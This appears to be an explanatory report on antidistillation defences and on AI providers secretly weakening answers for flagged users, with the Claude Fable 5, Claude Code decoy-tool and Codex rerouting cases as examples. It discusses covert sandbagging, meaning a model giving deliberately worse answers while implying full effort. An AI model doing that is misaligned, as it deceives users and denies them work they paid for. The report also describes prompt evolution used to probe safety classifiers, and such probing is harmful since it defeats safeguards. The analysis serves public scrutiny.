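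Savani and colleagues measured this trade-off on mathematics problems and found that increasing the strength lowered both models' accuracy, but the student's fell much faster. The method did considerably better than making the teacher more random, which also spoils the traces but lowers the teacher's accuracy more for the same harm to the student. How much accuracy the teacher loses depends on the strength the provider chooses, which could differ for each account.

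Other researchers have tried to avoid this problem. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues published a method called trace rewriting at the ACL language-technology conference in 2026. The provider rewrites a reasoning trace while keeping the answer correct and the text coherent. Simply instructing a language model to rewrite the trace strongly hindered student models and maintained or even improved the teacher's accuracy. They also used rewriting to plant a signature that a provider could later look for in a suspected copy. The signature doesn't prevent copying, but it provides evidence of it without making the answer worse.

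DOGe, a defence that Li, Tan and colleagues proposed in 2025, retrains only the final layer of the teacher model so that its outputs remain useful to people but work badly as training data for a student model. In their tests, the teacher kept its general performance while students trained on its outputs did far worse. Anthropic has promised never to change the weights served under a given snapshot name, and applying DOGe to an existing snapshot would break that promise. Antidistillation sampling and trace rewriting would not, because they leave the weights unchanged.

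Ding and colleagues aim to rework reasoning traces so that people can still read them in full and follow them, but a student model learns less from them. Their method removes the model's remarks to itself and changes the order of intermediate conclusions. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on the reworked traces scored 46.88% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 54.17% for one trained on the originals. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gap is equivalent to about two of them. The result can't be compared directly with Anthropic's because the students and tests were different, but it suggests that providers might be able to hinder copiers without reducing the reasoning to a brief summary.

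TraceGuard, another defence, is designed to be hard to notice, an approach that Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026) call "detectability-aware" antidistillation in *Hiding in Plain Sight*. This goal makes sense, because a distiller who can recognise spoiled traces can discard them or switch to another provider. But honest customers and auditors would look for the same signs, so they will also struggle to find a defence that hides well from distillers.

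### Whether honest users lose nothing

The promise to legitimate customers has not fully held for the measures already in use. 许 reports that Anthropic acknowledged that some developers had to update their software, that the classifier blocks a small share of innocent requests, and that blocked customers have to pay. These burdens are modest for most people, and Anthropic disclosed them.

For altered output, the promise rests largely on the teacher's benchmark accuracy, which is a narrow measure of what a customer gets. A model can reach the right answer through reasoning that is harder to follow, and its score on a mathematics test will not change. Someone who uses the reasoning trace to learn a subject or check an argument would notice the difference more than someone who needs only the final number.

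The benchmarks also reflect a setting that has become less common, since most of these methods protect visible reasoning and the leading providers already hide theirs. To add much protection, those providers would have to alter the summaries or the final answers. Customers depend directly on the final answers, and a provider has less room to reword a working program than a long reasoning trace.

How much copiers lose is also uncertain. Research in 2026 found that evaluations of these defences had no shared *threat model*, a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. One evaluation might assume a student that simply imitates every trace it receives, while another allows the distiller to filter the data or continue training afterwards. A defence can look strong under one assumption and weak under the other, so the reported losses can't be compared directly.

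Research from 2026 also found that later reinforcement learning can undo some of the defences. This is plausible because a student that learns from its own successful attempts no longer depends on the teacher's wording. Serious laboratories routinely use reinforcement learning, so tests that stop after imitation probably overstate the protection. The evidence for withholding traces is somewhat better, since OpenAI's students still showed a difference after reinforcement learning, although they received only a little.

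Honest users keep getting worse answers even after a defence stops working. Suppose, with invented figures, that altered output lowers the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 88% and the student's from 60% to 45%. Customers get 20 more wrong answers in every thousand, and the student loses 15 points. If the student then recovers to 58% through further training, customers still get the 20 extra wrong answers, but the student is only 2 points worse off. The harm to customers is then much harder to justify, and a provider can't tell whether this has happened unless it tests the defence against a student that keeps training.

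A provider could reduce the total harm by altering answers only for flagged accounts. Few honest customers would then be affected, but each of them would get the full drop in quality without knowing it. The provider would also find it harder to correct its detector, because customers can't report a change they haven't noticed. Anthropic, for example, uses reports of wrongly blocked requests to make its safeguards more precise.

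## Cases in which suspicion led to a hidden change in service

The hidden safeguard on Claude Fable 5 lasted about two days in June 2026. It weakened answers to requests for help with building frontier AI models. Some news reports confused these requests with attempts to distil Claude.

### What Anthropic disclosed on June 9

The passage that caused the outcry was on page 13 of Fable 5's system card, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic wrote that it had limited Claude's effectiveness for requests "targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development". Its examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text), systems for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. The same model would still answer these requests, but less well,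 through methods "such as" the three below. Anthropic didn't specify which of them it used.

*Prompt modification* changes the text the model reads. If an engineer asked why a large training run kept slowing down, the provider could add an instruction to give only general advice. The engineer would see the original question and a plausible but vague answer.

A *steering vector* changes the model's internal calculations. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Researchers can record these numbers while the model handles two contrasting sets of prompts, for example expert and beginner explanations of the same subjects, and subtract the beginner average from the expert one. The difference is the steering vector. To use it, the provider's software adds a multiple of it to the model's numbers at a chosen layer:

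new numbers = old numbers + (strength × steering vector)

With this vector, a negative strength would push answers towards the beginner's level.

*Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. For example, a table of weights with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns holds 64 million numbers. In a common version, the change to that table is the product of two thin tables, 8,000 by 16 and 16 by 8,000, which together hold 256,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. A provider can store these extra weights and apply them only to flagged requests. It is debatable whether this would break Anthropic's promise never to change the weights behind a snapshot, because the original weights would be intact but the flagged customer's answers would also depend on the extra ones.

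These methods can do more damage than their designers intend. In the model welfare section of the revised system card, Anthropic reported that early prototypes made the model fail repeatedly at reasoning. The version it launched did not increase the signs of apparent distress it tracked. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how much worse that version made the answers.

Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to come mainly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If all of it came from 0.1% of organisations, and these sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened responses to 30% of their requests. If they were heavy users who sent 3% of all traffic, the share would have been 1%. The safeguard therefore posed little risk to most customers, but it could have given a few of them worse help with much of their work. Outsiders couldn't check the estimate because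 they had no notices to count.

### Why this was not a distillation pretext

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the limits. Recent models could speed up their own development, and the company worried about helping other developers build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also restrict the people most willing to ignore those terms.

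*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reproduces the wording of the original card, which listed distillation among the visible safeguards. The hidden limits depended on what a request was about, whereas distillation depends on how the customer uses the answer. Someone could distill Claude using only ordinary programming tasks and never trigger the limits, while an engineer designing a training pipeline could trigger them without ever training a model on Claude's answers.

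Some press coverage missed this. WinBuzzer (2026) called the hidden limits "anti-distillation safeguards" and described the affected requests as suspected distillation. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model and that the restriction was undocumented. The card contradicts both claims. Quiroz-Gutierrez also described a switch to a less capable model, which Anthropic introduced only afterwards.

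The case is still relevant to distillation because Anthropic had a working way to weaken answers only for flagged requests, and was willing to use it on customers for a partly commercial reason. It could have connected the same system to a distillation detector, but there is no evidence that it did, or that its stated reasons for the limits were false.

By June 11, after the backlash, a spokesperson was also citing national security, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that the safeguards kept Claude from eroding the lead of the US and its allies in chips and the software that runs them. Although a reason that first appears after criticism invites suspicion, this one fits the original measure, because the card had named chip design as an example from the start.

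### Anthropic's case for hiding the limits

Anthropic announced the switch to a visible fallback late on Wednesday, June 10, the day after the launch. On Friday, June 12, the US government forced the company to suspend access to its Fable and Mythos models, as Lambert (2026) described in *Welcome to the AGI era of AI governance*. Access later resumed, but outsiders had at most three days to test the hidden version, and nobody appears to have published a measurement of it.

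When Anthropic reversed the policy, it explained that it had hidden the safeguard to release Fable quickly "with very few false positives". A visible safeguard would have taken longer, it said, because people can probe it and it therefore has to be robust. Hiding the safeguard also allowed narrower targeting. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the statement, in which Anthropic also called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

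The argument about probing is sound, though limited. If Fable shows a notice whenever it blocks a request, someone who wants help with a forbidden task can keep rewording the request until the notice stops appearing. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the UK AI Security Institute has automated this process with a method that evolves prompts according to whether Anthropic's classifiers flag them. To keep a safety margin, the provider has to flag requests that are well short of dangerous, which catches more innocent work. If the only sign of a block is a slightly worse answer, the attacker learns much less from each attempt, and the provider can draw the line closer to the dangerous requests.

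Anthropic told Goldman (2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*) that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible classifiers. One reader of the LessWrong essay reported that Fable had already handed over to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper, an apparently innocent request. The reader added that the work was good and that, without the notice, they would not have known about the switch.

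It's less clear that secrecy would have stopped the most capable opponents. Another commenter argued that a Chinese laboratory would study the weakened answers for a few hours, learn to recognise them, and treat them as refusals. Someone replied by asking how a laboratory could do this if it had never seen Fable's full-strength work on AI research. Both have a point, since the laboratory could compare Fable's answers with another strong model's but would struggle to tell a deliberate limit from an ordinary weakness.

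The essay's author also asked why Anthropic didn't use hidden limits against hackers if such limits are harder to probe. A model that pretended to search for vulnerabilities and reported none would also be hard to probe. Anthropic had accepted broad, visible filters for cybersecurity and hid its limits only in the field where its customers might become its competitors. Its explanation doesn't address this difference, which matters because misuse in cybersecurity seems at least as dangerous as help with training a model.

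### What the critics objected to

Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy and others to the restriction itself. Jonathon Ready, a developer whose post drew attention to the passage, had trained custom ranking and search models for a small travel app. Such work was once done in AI laboratories, and the card did not clearly distinguish it from frontier development. If Claude gave bad advice about one of these models, Ready wrote, there would be no way to know whether Claude was confused, the problem was unsolvable, or a hidden policy had taken effect.

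This harm affects many more people than the safeguard does. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong review otherwise sympathetic to Anthropic, argued that a hidden limit that affects 0.03% of queries but makes people worry about 3% of them does more harm than a visible one that affects 0.3%. The 3% is a guess, but the argument holds as long as the worry spreads well beyond the flagged requests, and it evidently did. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reported that its author's friends in AI safety research hesitated to use Fable because they couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the limits.

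In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, but asked why there was no similar classifier for AI research. Treating that field differently made the measure look like a way to protect the company's lead. Lambert also wrote that a model which becomes less intelligent without notifying the user is "categorically misaligned AI". Anthropic soon introduced the kind of classifier Lambert had asked about. Lambert praised the speed of the change but wrote that it didn't fully restore trust.

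Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the undisclosed degradation "shockingly hostile". Ball was more concerned about the reputation of AI safety, and Goldman quotes Ball's view that the policy had greatly strengthened the argument that safety is hype "to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". This objection carries some weight because Ball wasn't opposed to safeguards in general. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Ball later credited Anthropic with correcting the mistake quickly and considered its other restrictions crude but basically necessary.

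Making the limits visible does not address the objection of Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the nonprofit research group fast.ai. Howard objected that Anthropic allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research while promising to sabotage others who tried, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. He proposed that the laboratory with the top model agree not to use it for frontier work, while everyone else has access. This would slow the leader and help the rest catch up. Anthropic, however, said it feared that other developers would catch up without adequate safeguards. The choice between the two policies depends on whether one company with a lead is more dangerous than several equally advanced companies, and neither side demonstrated the answer.

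Simon Willison doubted the justification itself. The idea that models might accelerate their own improvement still felt like science fiction to Willison, who also disliked a model silently corrupting its replies to slow research that conflicted with Anthropic's goals. Even after the reversal, Willison wanted the company to drop this category of refusal entirely. The science-fiction objection is less convincing now that AI does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, but the complaint that a provider was deciding which lawful research its customers could do well still holds.

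On secrecy, the critics had the better case, and Anthropic conceded it. The company kept the restriction itself, and that dispute continues.

### What Claude's constitution allows

Anthropic had published its own standard on this subject five months earlier in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document it uses in training to describe how Claude should behave. If Claude decides to help with a task, it should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. It should not give a deliberately worse answer while implying that the answer is the best available, which the document calls "deceptively sandbagging its response". Claude need not explain why it is declining, but it should be open about not helping.

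A visible fallback easily meets this standard. The hidden limits produced exactly the kind of answer that the passage forbids, but they have a technical defence. The passage covers what Claude chooses to do, and a model weakened by a steering vector may still be giving the best answer it can. On that reading, Anthropic deceived people but Claude didn't. The distinction matters very little to customers, because a promise about the model's honesty is useful to them only if it covers the answers they receive.

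Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* draws the same conclusion. It recommends that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that change answers only under certain conditions, and that they apply their published standards to the whole served model. Such a pledge would at least give an employee who found a hidden intervention a clear reason to report it.

### What users see now

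Flagged users can now see the switch to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic describes the safeguard's target as a "narrow set" of tasks. Its current examples are distributed training, chip design and writing kernels (the low-level programs that carry out a chip's calculations) for certain non-standard chips. Adding kernels fits the national security reason. Pretraining pipelines are no longer among the examples, but they may still be covered because the list isn't complete.

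### Decoy tools in Claude Code

Anthropic had considered another hidden measure a few months before, this one explicitly about distillation. On March 31, 2026, people noticed that the company had accidentally published the readable source code of Claude Code's client, the part that runs on the customer's computer. The blogger alex000kim found an option in the code called "ANTI_DISTILLATION_CC".

Claude Code normally gives the model a list of tools, such as ones for reading files and running commands, with a description of each. When the option is on, the client signals Anthropic's server to add fake tools to the list. Someone who recorded the traffic to train a rival model would collect misleading examples of tool use.

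The client made this request only if four conditions held: Anthropic had built the feature into that copy of the client, the user was working from the command line, the client was connected directly to Anthropic's API, and a remote switch was on. None of these conditions is a test of whether the user looks like a distiller, though Anthropic could have turned on the remote switch for suspicious accounts alone, for a random sample, or for everyone.

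The client code shows that Anthropic had built a way to ask for decoys. The server's code did not leak, so the available code doesn't show how the server responded, how many sessions (if any) received decoys, or what the fake tools looked like.

The decoys could harm honest users, but this is unproven. Because the server adds them, a recording made on the customer's side would capture them mainly through Claude's output, for example when Claude mentions a fake tool or tries to use one. In an honest user's session, that would waste a step or cause an error. If Claude always ignored the decoys, they would do that user little harm, but they would also do little to spoil a distiller's data. Running the same tasks with and without decoys could have tested for harm, but no such comparison seems to be public.

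The leaked code contained a second measure against distillation, which substituted a summary for the text Claude writes between tool calls. In the leaked version, it applied only to Anthropic's staff.

### OpenAI's rerouting of suspected hackers

OpenAI's case began on the afternoon of February 12, 2026, when a subscriber to Codex, the company's programming tool, noticed that it had become much slower and felt very different from that morning. The subscriber turned on detailed logging, found that GPT-5.2 was answering in place of GPT-5.3-Codex, and asked on Hacker News whether others had seen the same (*Ask HN*, 2026).

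OpenAI had a policy that would explain this. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it classed as having high cybersecurity capability, and requests that OpenAI's classifiers found suspicious were sent to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI acknowledged in *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, that the system could mistake legitimate work for an attack. It also said that only the latest test version of Codex's command-line program displayed a notice of rerouting, and that its other clients would do so within days. OpenAI had therefore begun rerouting requests before most of its clients could notify users.

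Some of the rerouting was probably an error. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion posted by usefulposter wrote that a bug, since fixed, had wrongly flagged users. The commenter cited no evidence, and nothing public shows whether the bug affected the subscriber who checked the logs.

Users could get GPT-5.3-Codex back by verifying their identity, a considerable demand on someone flagged by mistake. OpenAI was then restricting whole accounts but planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), the notice appeared in both the command-line program and the app by the end of April. Repeated flags could still lead OpenAI to reroute everything an account sent. Vaughan also found dozens of false positives in users' reports on the program's public issue tracker.

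The subscriber could identify the switch because OpenAI's response included the name of the model that had answered. The same check would not have revealed a weakened answer from Fable 5 in June, since Fable 5 had written it.

| Case | Stated reason | Whom it affected | Notice given | How it came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Not speeding up other developers' risky systems; enforcing the ban on competing models | People seeking help with frontier model development; an estimated 0.03% of traffic | A passage in the system card, but nothing with the answer | Readers found the passage within hours | Anthropic apologised and switched to a visible fallback |
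| Decoy tools in Claude Code, found March 2026 | Distillation, judging by the option's name | Unknown; command-line users could have received them | None in the product, as far as is known | Anthropic accidentally published the client's source code | Use on the server and harm to users both unproven |
| Rerouting from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, early 2026 | Preventing cyberattacks | Users whose requests or accounts OpenAI flagged, some of them wrongly | A public policy and the model's name in the logs; at first, most clients showed no notice | A user investigated slow, unfamiliar answers | OpenAI added notices to the product and kept the rerouting |

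## Could detection serve as a pretext? Motives, opportunities and restraints

Anthropic and OpenAI have both weakened answers for selected customers without telling all of them at the time. Nobody has shown that either company used a distillation defence as a pretext for doing so. The suspicion that a provider could rests on four premises: only the provider sees the evidence behind a flag; it keeps its criteria secret, for a good security reason; it can gain from giving weaker answers; and the customer can't tell a weakened answer from an ordinary failure on a hard question. If all four are true, the misuse could go unnoticed for a long time.

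### How well the premises hold

An accused customer can't see most of the evidence, which consists of payment records, network addresses and other people's requests. But outsiders see parts of the larger campaigns. Anthropic checked the timing of MiniMax's requests against that company's public product plans, and other firms sometimes saw the same actors on their own systems. This outside evidence makes it hard to invent a whole campaign, but it doesn't help a small company with one flagged account, because nobody outside the provider is likely to look at that account.

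Secrecy about the criteria is justified up to a point. If distillers knew that a provider investigated anyone who sent 10,000 similar prompts a day, they would stay just below that number. But a provider can hide its thresholds and still publish the kinds of behaviour it looks for. Semafor reports that OpenAI described its warning signs to Congress in February 2026: users who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning, or generate large amounts of synthetic data. OpenAI uses both machine learning and human reviewers to find them. The list gives customers a rough idea of what attracts suspicion. But a detector based on these signs could easily become too broad, because companies that test their own software routinely score responses and generate synthetic data. Toner told the Senate committee that outside researchers, including academics, commonly distil the major companies'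 models for their research, and that this is largely seen as legitimate.

A customer who gets one poor answer has almost no chance of telling whether the model was weakened or the question was hard. Having many answers, or a second account for comparison, makes this easier, but few customers test the services they buy. Distillers do, so a hidden change aimed at them is most likely to go unnoticed by ordinary customers.

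### What a provider would gain

Altering outputs is a poor way to save money. Antidistillation sampling and trace rewriting both require computation on top of running the full model. A steering vector adds very little to the cost but doesn't reduce it unless the weakened answers are shorter.

Rerouting to a cheaper model saves much money only if the provider reroutes a lot of traffic. If the weaker model costs 40% as much to run, rerouting 0.1% of all traffic would cut the provider's computing bill by 0.06%, too little to justify risking a scandal. To save 6%, the provider would have to reroute 10% of its traffic, which would affect so many customers that they would probably start comparing their results.

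A provider has more reason to make this saving on subscribers than on customers who pay by the token, because a subscriber pays a flat fee, so heavier use raises the provider's costs but not its revenue. To use invented figures again, if a subscriber pays $200 a month and uses $600 worth of computing power, sending half of that work to a weaker model that costs 40% as much to run saves $180. A distillation detector is also likely to flag heavy subscribers, because the US security agencies recommend watching for accounts whose usage is high for their subscription. A genuine distillation detector and a cost-cutting scheme would therefore select many of the same accounts, so the choice of accounts alone doesn't show which one a provider is running.

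Holding back competitors is a better motive for altering outputs than saving money, because it doesn't depend on any savings and may require only a few well-chosen targets. Some customers build programming tools that compete with the provider's own, and worse answers would make their products worse. No public evidence shows a provider doing this to them, but it would cost little and affect too little traffic to show up in general complaints.

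### Three routes to misuse

The least plausible kind of pretext is an invented suspicion, where a provider flags an account that it knows is innocent. Employees would have to create or approve a false record, and a provider rarely needs one because real distillation gives it plenty of grounds for suspicion. OpenAI traced the campaign it disclosed in September back to the first week of July, and Anthropic matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The companies hold most of the underlying evidence, but it is unlikely that several competitors and three government agencies all made up the same problem.

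The official account contains errors, or at least loose claims. The NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. The agencies also list GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot used, although OpenAI gives that model's weights away under a licence that lets people build on them. These mistakes suggest that people who are confident about a threat can be careless about what they count as part of it, not that the campaigns were fictional.

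In another route, the provider carelessly sets a real detector too broadly, and nobody has to lie. The provider loses something to a competitor when the detector misses a distiller, but most of the harm from flagging an innocent customer falls on that customer. If the response is hidden, the provider may not get a complaint. A company that responds only to the harm it can see will therefore tend to flag too many people. This happened in cybersecurity, where OpenAI's rerouting caught ordinary programmers.

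The last route is to apply a tool built for use against distillers to other targets. A mild, fully disclosed example is Anthropic's charge for blocked requests, which is meant to deter repeated extraction attempts but also covers its biology safeguard, which is unrelated to distillation. A provider could extend a hidden tool in the same way, through a series of steps that each sound reasonable, and customers couldn't object because nothing would be announced.

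On the evidence, an overly broad detector is the most plausible of the three and probably already exists somewhere. Widening the targets of a hidden tool is less well supported, since no provider is known to have done it with a distillation defence, but it could do more damage. A provider can measure an overly broad detector's errors against its intended target, but once that target has changed, a low error rate is no longer evidence that legitimate users are unaffected.

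### What holds a provider back

Customers leave when a service gets worse, even if they never learn why. A developer whose programs keep failing will try another company's model, and can often do so within a day. Price competition adds to this pressure, because a provider that quietly gives less for the same money is raising its price. According to Semafor, OpenAI president Greg Brockman told reporters that people now care about price, which he said had not been true three months earlier. But competition also pushes providers to cut costs, and one way to do that is to serve a cheaper model under the same name.

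Being able to switch to a rival provider protects customers less if companies share their suspicions. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories and with cloud providers, and the three agencies want companies to correlate activity across the industry. This makes sense against distillers who spread their requests across companies, but one company's false positive could make an innocent customer look suspicious to the others. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the customer would find it very hard to discover.

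Contracts help mainly after someone has found the problem. A business that pays for a named model and gets a weaker one may have a claim for breach of contract or misleading advertising. The business would first have to prove that the model was switched, and the provider could reply that its terms allow it to act against suspected distillation.

The risk of leaks restrains large schemes more than small ones. A hidden measure needs engineers to build it, someone to choose its targets, and support staff to answer complaints. Any of them could reveal it, and software can expose it by accident, as happened with Claude Code's decoy tools. A measure aimed at 50 accounts for a week might involve only a handful of people.

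Anthropic has offered a more direct reason to doubt the money motive. According to 许, the company said in October 2026 that it had given up "meaningful revenue" by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. It added that AI companies often have an incentive to do nothing, because defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers. This is a good point, because a company that cared only about this month's sales would leave the distillers alone.

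It is unclear how much revenue Anthropic gave up, and the figure comes from the company itself. At a hypothetical average price of $5 per million tokens, each trillion tokens would bring in $5 million. If Anthropic's servers were full at the time, it could have sold the same capacity to other customers and lost much less.

More importantly, the lost revenue that Anthropic cites as a sign of good faith comes only from refusals and bans. A customer who gets a secretly weakened answer keeps paying, so a provider that wanted to hinder a customer without losing the revenue would prefer hidden degradation.

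### What the US government has asked for

On April 23, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes it as finding that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale" campaigns. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, planned to share intelligence with American AI companies and help them develop defences. Kratsios also wrote that, as these defences improve, foreign developers should have "little confidence" in the integrity and reliability of models they build by distillation. A provider could read that as a hint that spoiling the data would be welcome, but Kratsios doesn't recommend it in the published accounts.

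On September 8, the three security agencies issued an advisory recommending three immediate actions for American AI companies. The second is to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts" so that the campaigns yield less. The other two are improving detection and sharing intelligence.

The agencies set some limits. They recognise distillation as a legitimate and useful research technique. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that they recommend degrading answers to "high-confidence" malicious requests without telling the user. The agencies also suggest informing legitimate researchers, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

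These limits are weaker than they sound. The advisory's executive summary refers only to "suspected" attempts and includes no threshold, time limit or appeal. High confidence is also hard to reach when distillation is rare, because even an accurate detector can then be wrong about most of its flags. Informing legitimate researchers helps those the provider already recognises as legitimate, but the researchers who most need the notice are those it has mistaken for distillers, and they wouldn't get it. The Next Web similarly objects that every false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers "with no way to know".

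Legislative proposals have focused on the distillers. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a congressional committee report that called for new legislation to raise civil and criminal penalties. Higher penalties would not settle what a provider may do to a customer it only suspects of distillation, and they would make a false accusation more serious for the accused.

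The advisory therefore encourages providers to alter outputs, but it doesn't change the law. Providers didn't need the agencies' permission to do this, and a recommendation doesn't release them from their contracts. The advisory could still have a considerable practical effect. In June, Anthropic apologised for hiding a restriction from users. A provider that hid one from suspected distillers today could answer its critics by citing the NSA and the FBI, and an employee who objected would find it harder to win the argument. A provider that refused to alter answers might have to explain why it had ignored official advice.

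Official backing can also lead companies to adopt defences that look better than they are. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* warns that when companies cite altered outputs as evidence of regulatory compliance, vague assumptions about the attacker can create "a false sense of security". The paper proposes that every evaluation state how many queries the attacker can send, how much data they have, and how they interact with the API. Otherwise, a provider could follow the government's advice by adopting a defence that stops only weak attackers and still harms wrongly flagged customers.

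So far there is little sign that providers have adopted the recommendation. None of the defences that Anthropic announced five weeks after the advisory secretly rewrites answers, judging by the company's description. A company that secretly rewrote answers might not announce it, but Anthropic presented these defences as an example for the industry and credited them with a steep fall in the data distillers collect. If visible measures work that well, providers have less reason to use hidden ones.

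### Comcast and BitTorrent

Internet providers have faced a similar accusation. In 2007 Comcast, the largest cable company in the United States, was secretly interfering with BitTorrent, a system that lets people download a file in pieces from one another. Each user's computer uploads pieces while it downloads others, which can strain a cable network because neighbouring homes share upload capacity.

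Robb Topolski, a software tester who shared old recordings of barbershop quartets, noticed that his uploads kept failing. He recorded the packets of data passing through his connection and found some that instructed his computer to end it. Comcast's equipment had forged these packets to look as if they came from the computer at the other end. That computer received forged packets too, so each program closed the connection as if the other had ended it.

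Topolski described this on an internet forum, and in October 2007 the Associated Press tested it. Reporters tried to transfer the King James Bible, which is free to copy, between computers on Comcast connections in two cities. Two of the three attempts failed, and the third began only after ten minutes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, then recorded the traffic at both ends and found packets that neither computer had sent.

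Comcast at first denied blocking any application. It later said it was only delaying some uploads at busy times so other customers' connections would keep working. Congestion was a real problem, so the dispute was mostly about whether delaying uploads was a suitable way to manage it.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, examined that fit in an order it adopted in August 2008 by three votes to two. It asked whether the practice served an important purpose and whether Comcast had tailored it carefully to that purpose. The majority found that the interference wasn't limited to busy hours or crowded neighbourhoods. It affected people who used BitTorrent lightly but not people who used huge amounts of capacity with other programs. Comcast could instead have slowed its heaviest users during congestion, whatever software they were running, or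 charged them more. The majority also noted that BitTorrent carried video that competed with Comcast's own television business, but its finding didn't depend on proving that this was the true motive.

The FCC ordered Comcast to disclose its methods and stop by the end of the year, but did not fine it. Comcast switched to a system that temporarily lowered the priority of heavy users' traffic when the network was congested. It later agreed to pay up to $16 million, at most $16 a person, to settle customers' lawsuits without admitting wrongdoing. In 2010 a federal appeals court threw out the FCC's order because the FCC had not shown it had the legal authority to issue it. The court did not rule that Comcast's practice had been reasonable.

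The comparison has limits. A forged packet is definite evidence, and anyone with access to both ends of a connection can find it. A weakened answer from a language model contains no such evidence, and there is no record of what the model would otherwise have written to compare it with. Customers of AI companies can also usually switch more easily than households with one cable company could. But the FCC's method still applies well, because it compares what a measure does with the reason given for it, which doesn't require knowing the company's actual motive.

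### Telling pretext from honest excess

The same comparison suggests five tests for separating a pretext from *honest excess*, a sincere defence that catches too many people.

| Test | Suggests honest excess | Suggests pretext | Comcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The people wrongly caught resemble the target, and their number falls as the detector improves | The measure catches people who don't resemble the target, or misses obvious targets | Caught light BitTorrent users and spared heavy users of other software |
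| Duration | The measure tightens and relaxes with the threat | It follows something else, such as demand for computing power, or outlasts the threat | Ran outside busy hours |
| Notice | The provider discloses what it safely can and answers questions truthfully | The provider denies the measure or describes it misleadingly | Denied blocking at first |
| Appeal | The provider looks for its mistakes and corrects them | Customers can't challenge a flag, or find it too costly to try | Customers couldn't challenge what they didn't know about |
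| Who benefits | The provider gains only when it stops a real target | The provider also gains from its mistakes | Carried less traffic and hindered a competitor to its television service |

Scope and duration are the most informative signs of pretext because either can directly contradict the stated reason. A lack of notice is weaker evidence in distillation cases than it was in Comcast's, since a real distiller can learn from a warning. That doesn't excuse a false denial, because a provider can decline to discuss its thresholds without telling customers that it never alters answers.

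A provider's benefit from detection is weak evidence of a pretext, because an honest defence also benefits the provider. It is stronger evidence when the provider gains from flagging innocent customers. A company that refuses an innocent customer's request without charging for it usually loses by the mistake and has a reason to fix it, whereas one that sends the customer to a cheaper model at the old price profits. Anthropic's charge for blocked requests slightly resembles the second case, though it applies only to the more accurate safeguards and the sums are probably small.

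By these tests, Anthropic's visible distillation defences look more like good-faith overreach than pretext. They target the extraction of reasoning, the company has described them in some detail, and it loses sales by blocking distillers. They are weakest on appeal, because customers who legitimately need full reasoning have no programme through which to request it. The secret alterations that the security agencies recommend would prevent customers from being notified, and so from making any real appeal. A provider that followed this advice could still keep the alterations narrow and end them when the threat passed, but its customers would have to trust that it had done so or find a way to measure it.

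## Why models get worse without any distillation defence

A customer who measures a fall in quality still has to find the cause. The best-documented causes are mistakes and ordinary product decisions, and an auditor has to rule them out before alleging intent.

| Cause | What a user would notice | A quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Lower numerical precision | A few more mistakes on hard tasks, with no clear pattern | None; it takes many repeated tests |
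| Routing fault | Repeated bad answers for some people while others get good ones | Try the same prompt from another account |
| Hardware-specific bug | Stray foreign characters, odd words or broken code, often on one platform only | Try the same model through another cloud company |
| Lower default effort | Quicker, shallower answers | Raise the effort setting |
| Edited system instructions | A change of length or style inside one app | Send the same prompt through the API |
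| Lost context | Forgetfulness and repetition in long sessions | Start a new session |
| Alias moved to a new version | A sudden change in style, speed or cost on one date | Read the model name in the response |

None of these checks proves much on a single try, because answers vary even when nothing has changed.

### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Most of the variation comes from random sampling. Setting the temperature to 0 removes that randomness by making the model always pick the most likely token, but the answers still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that an open model given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

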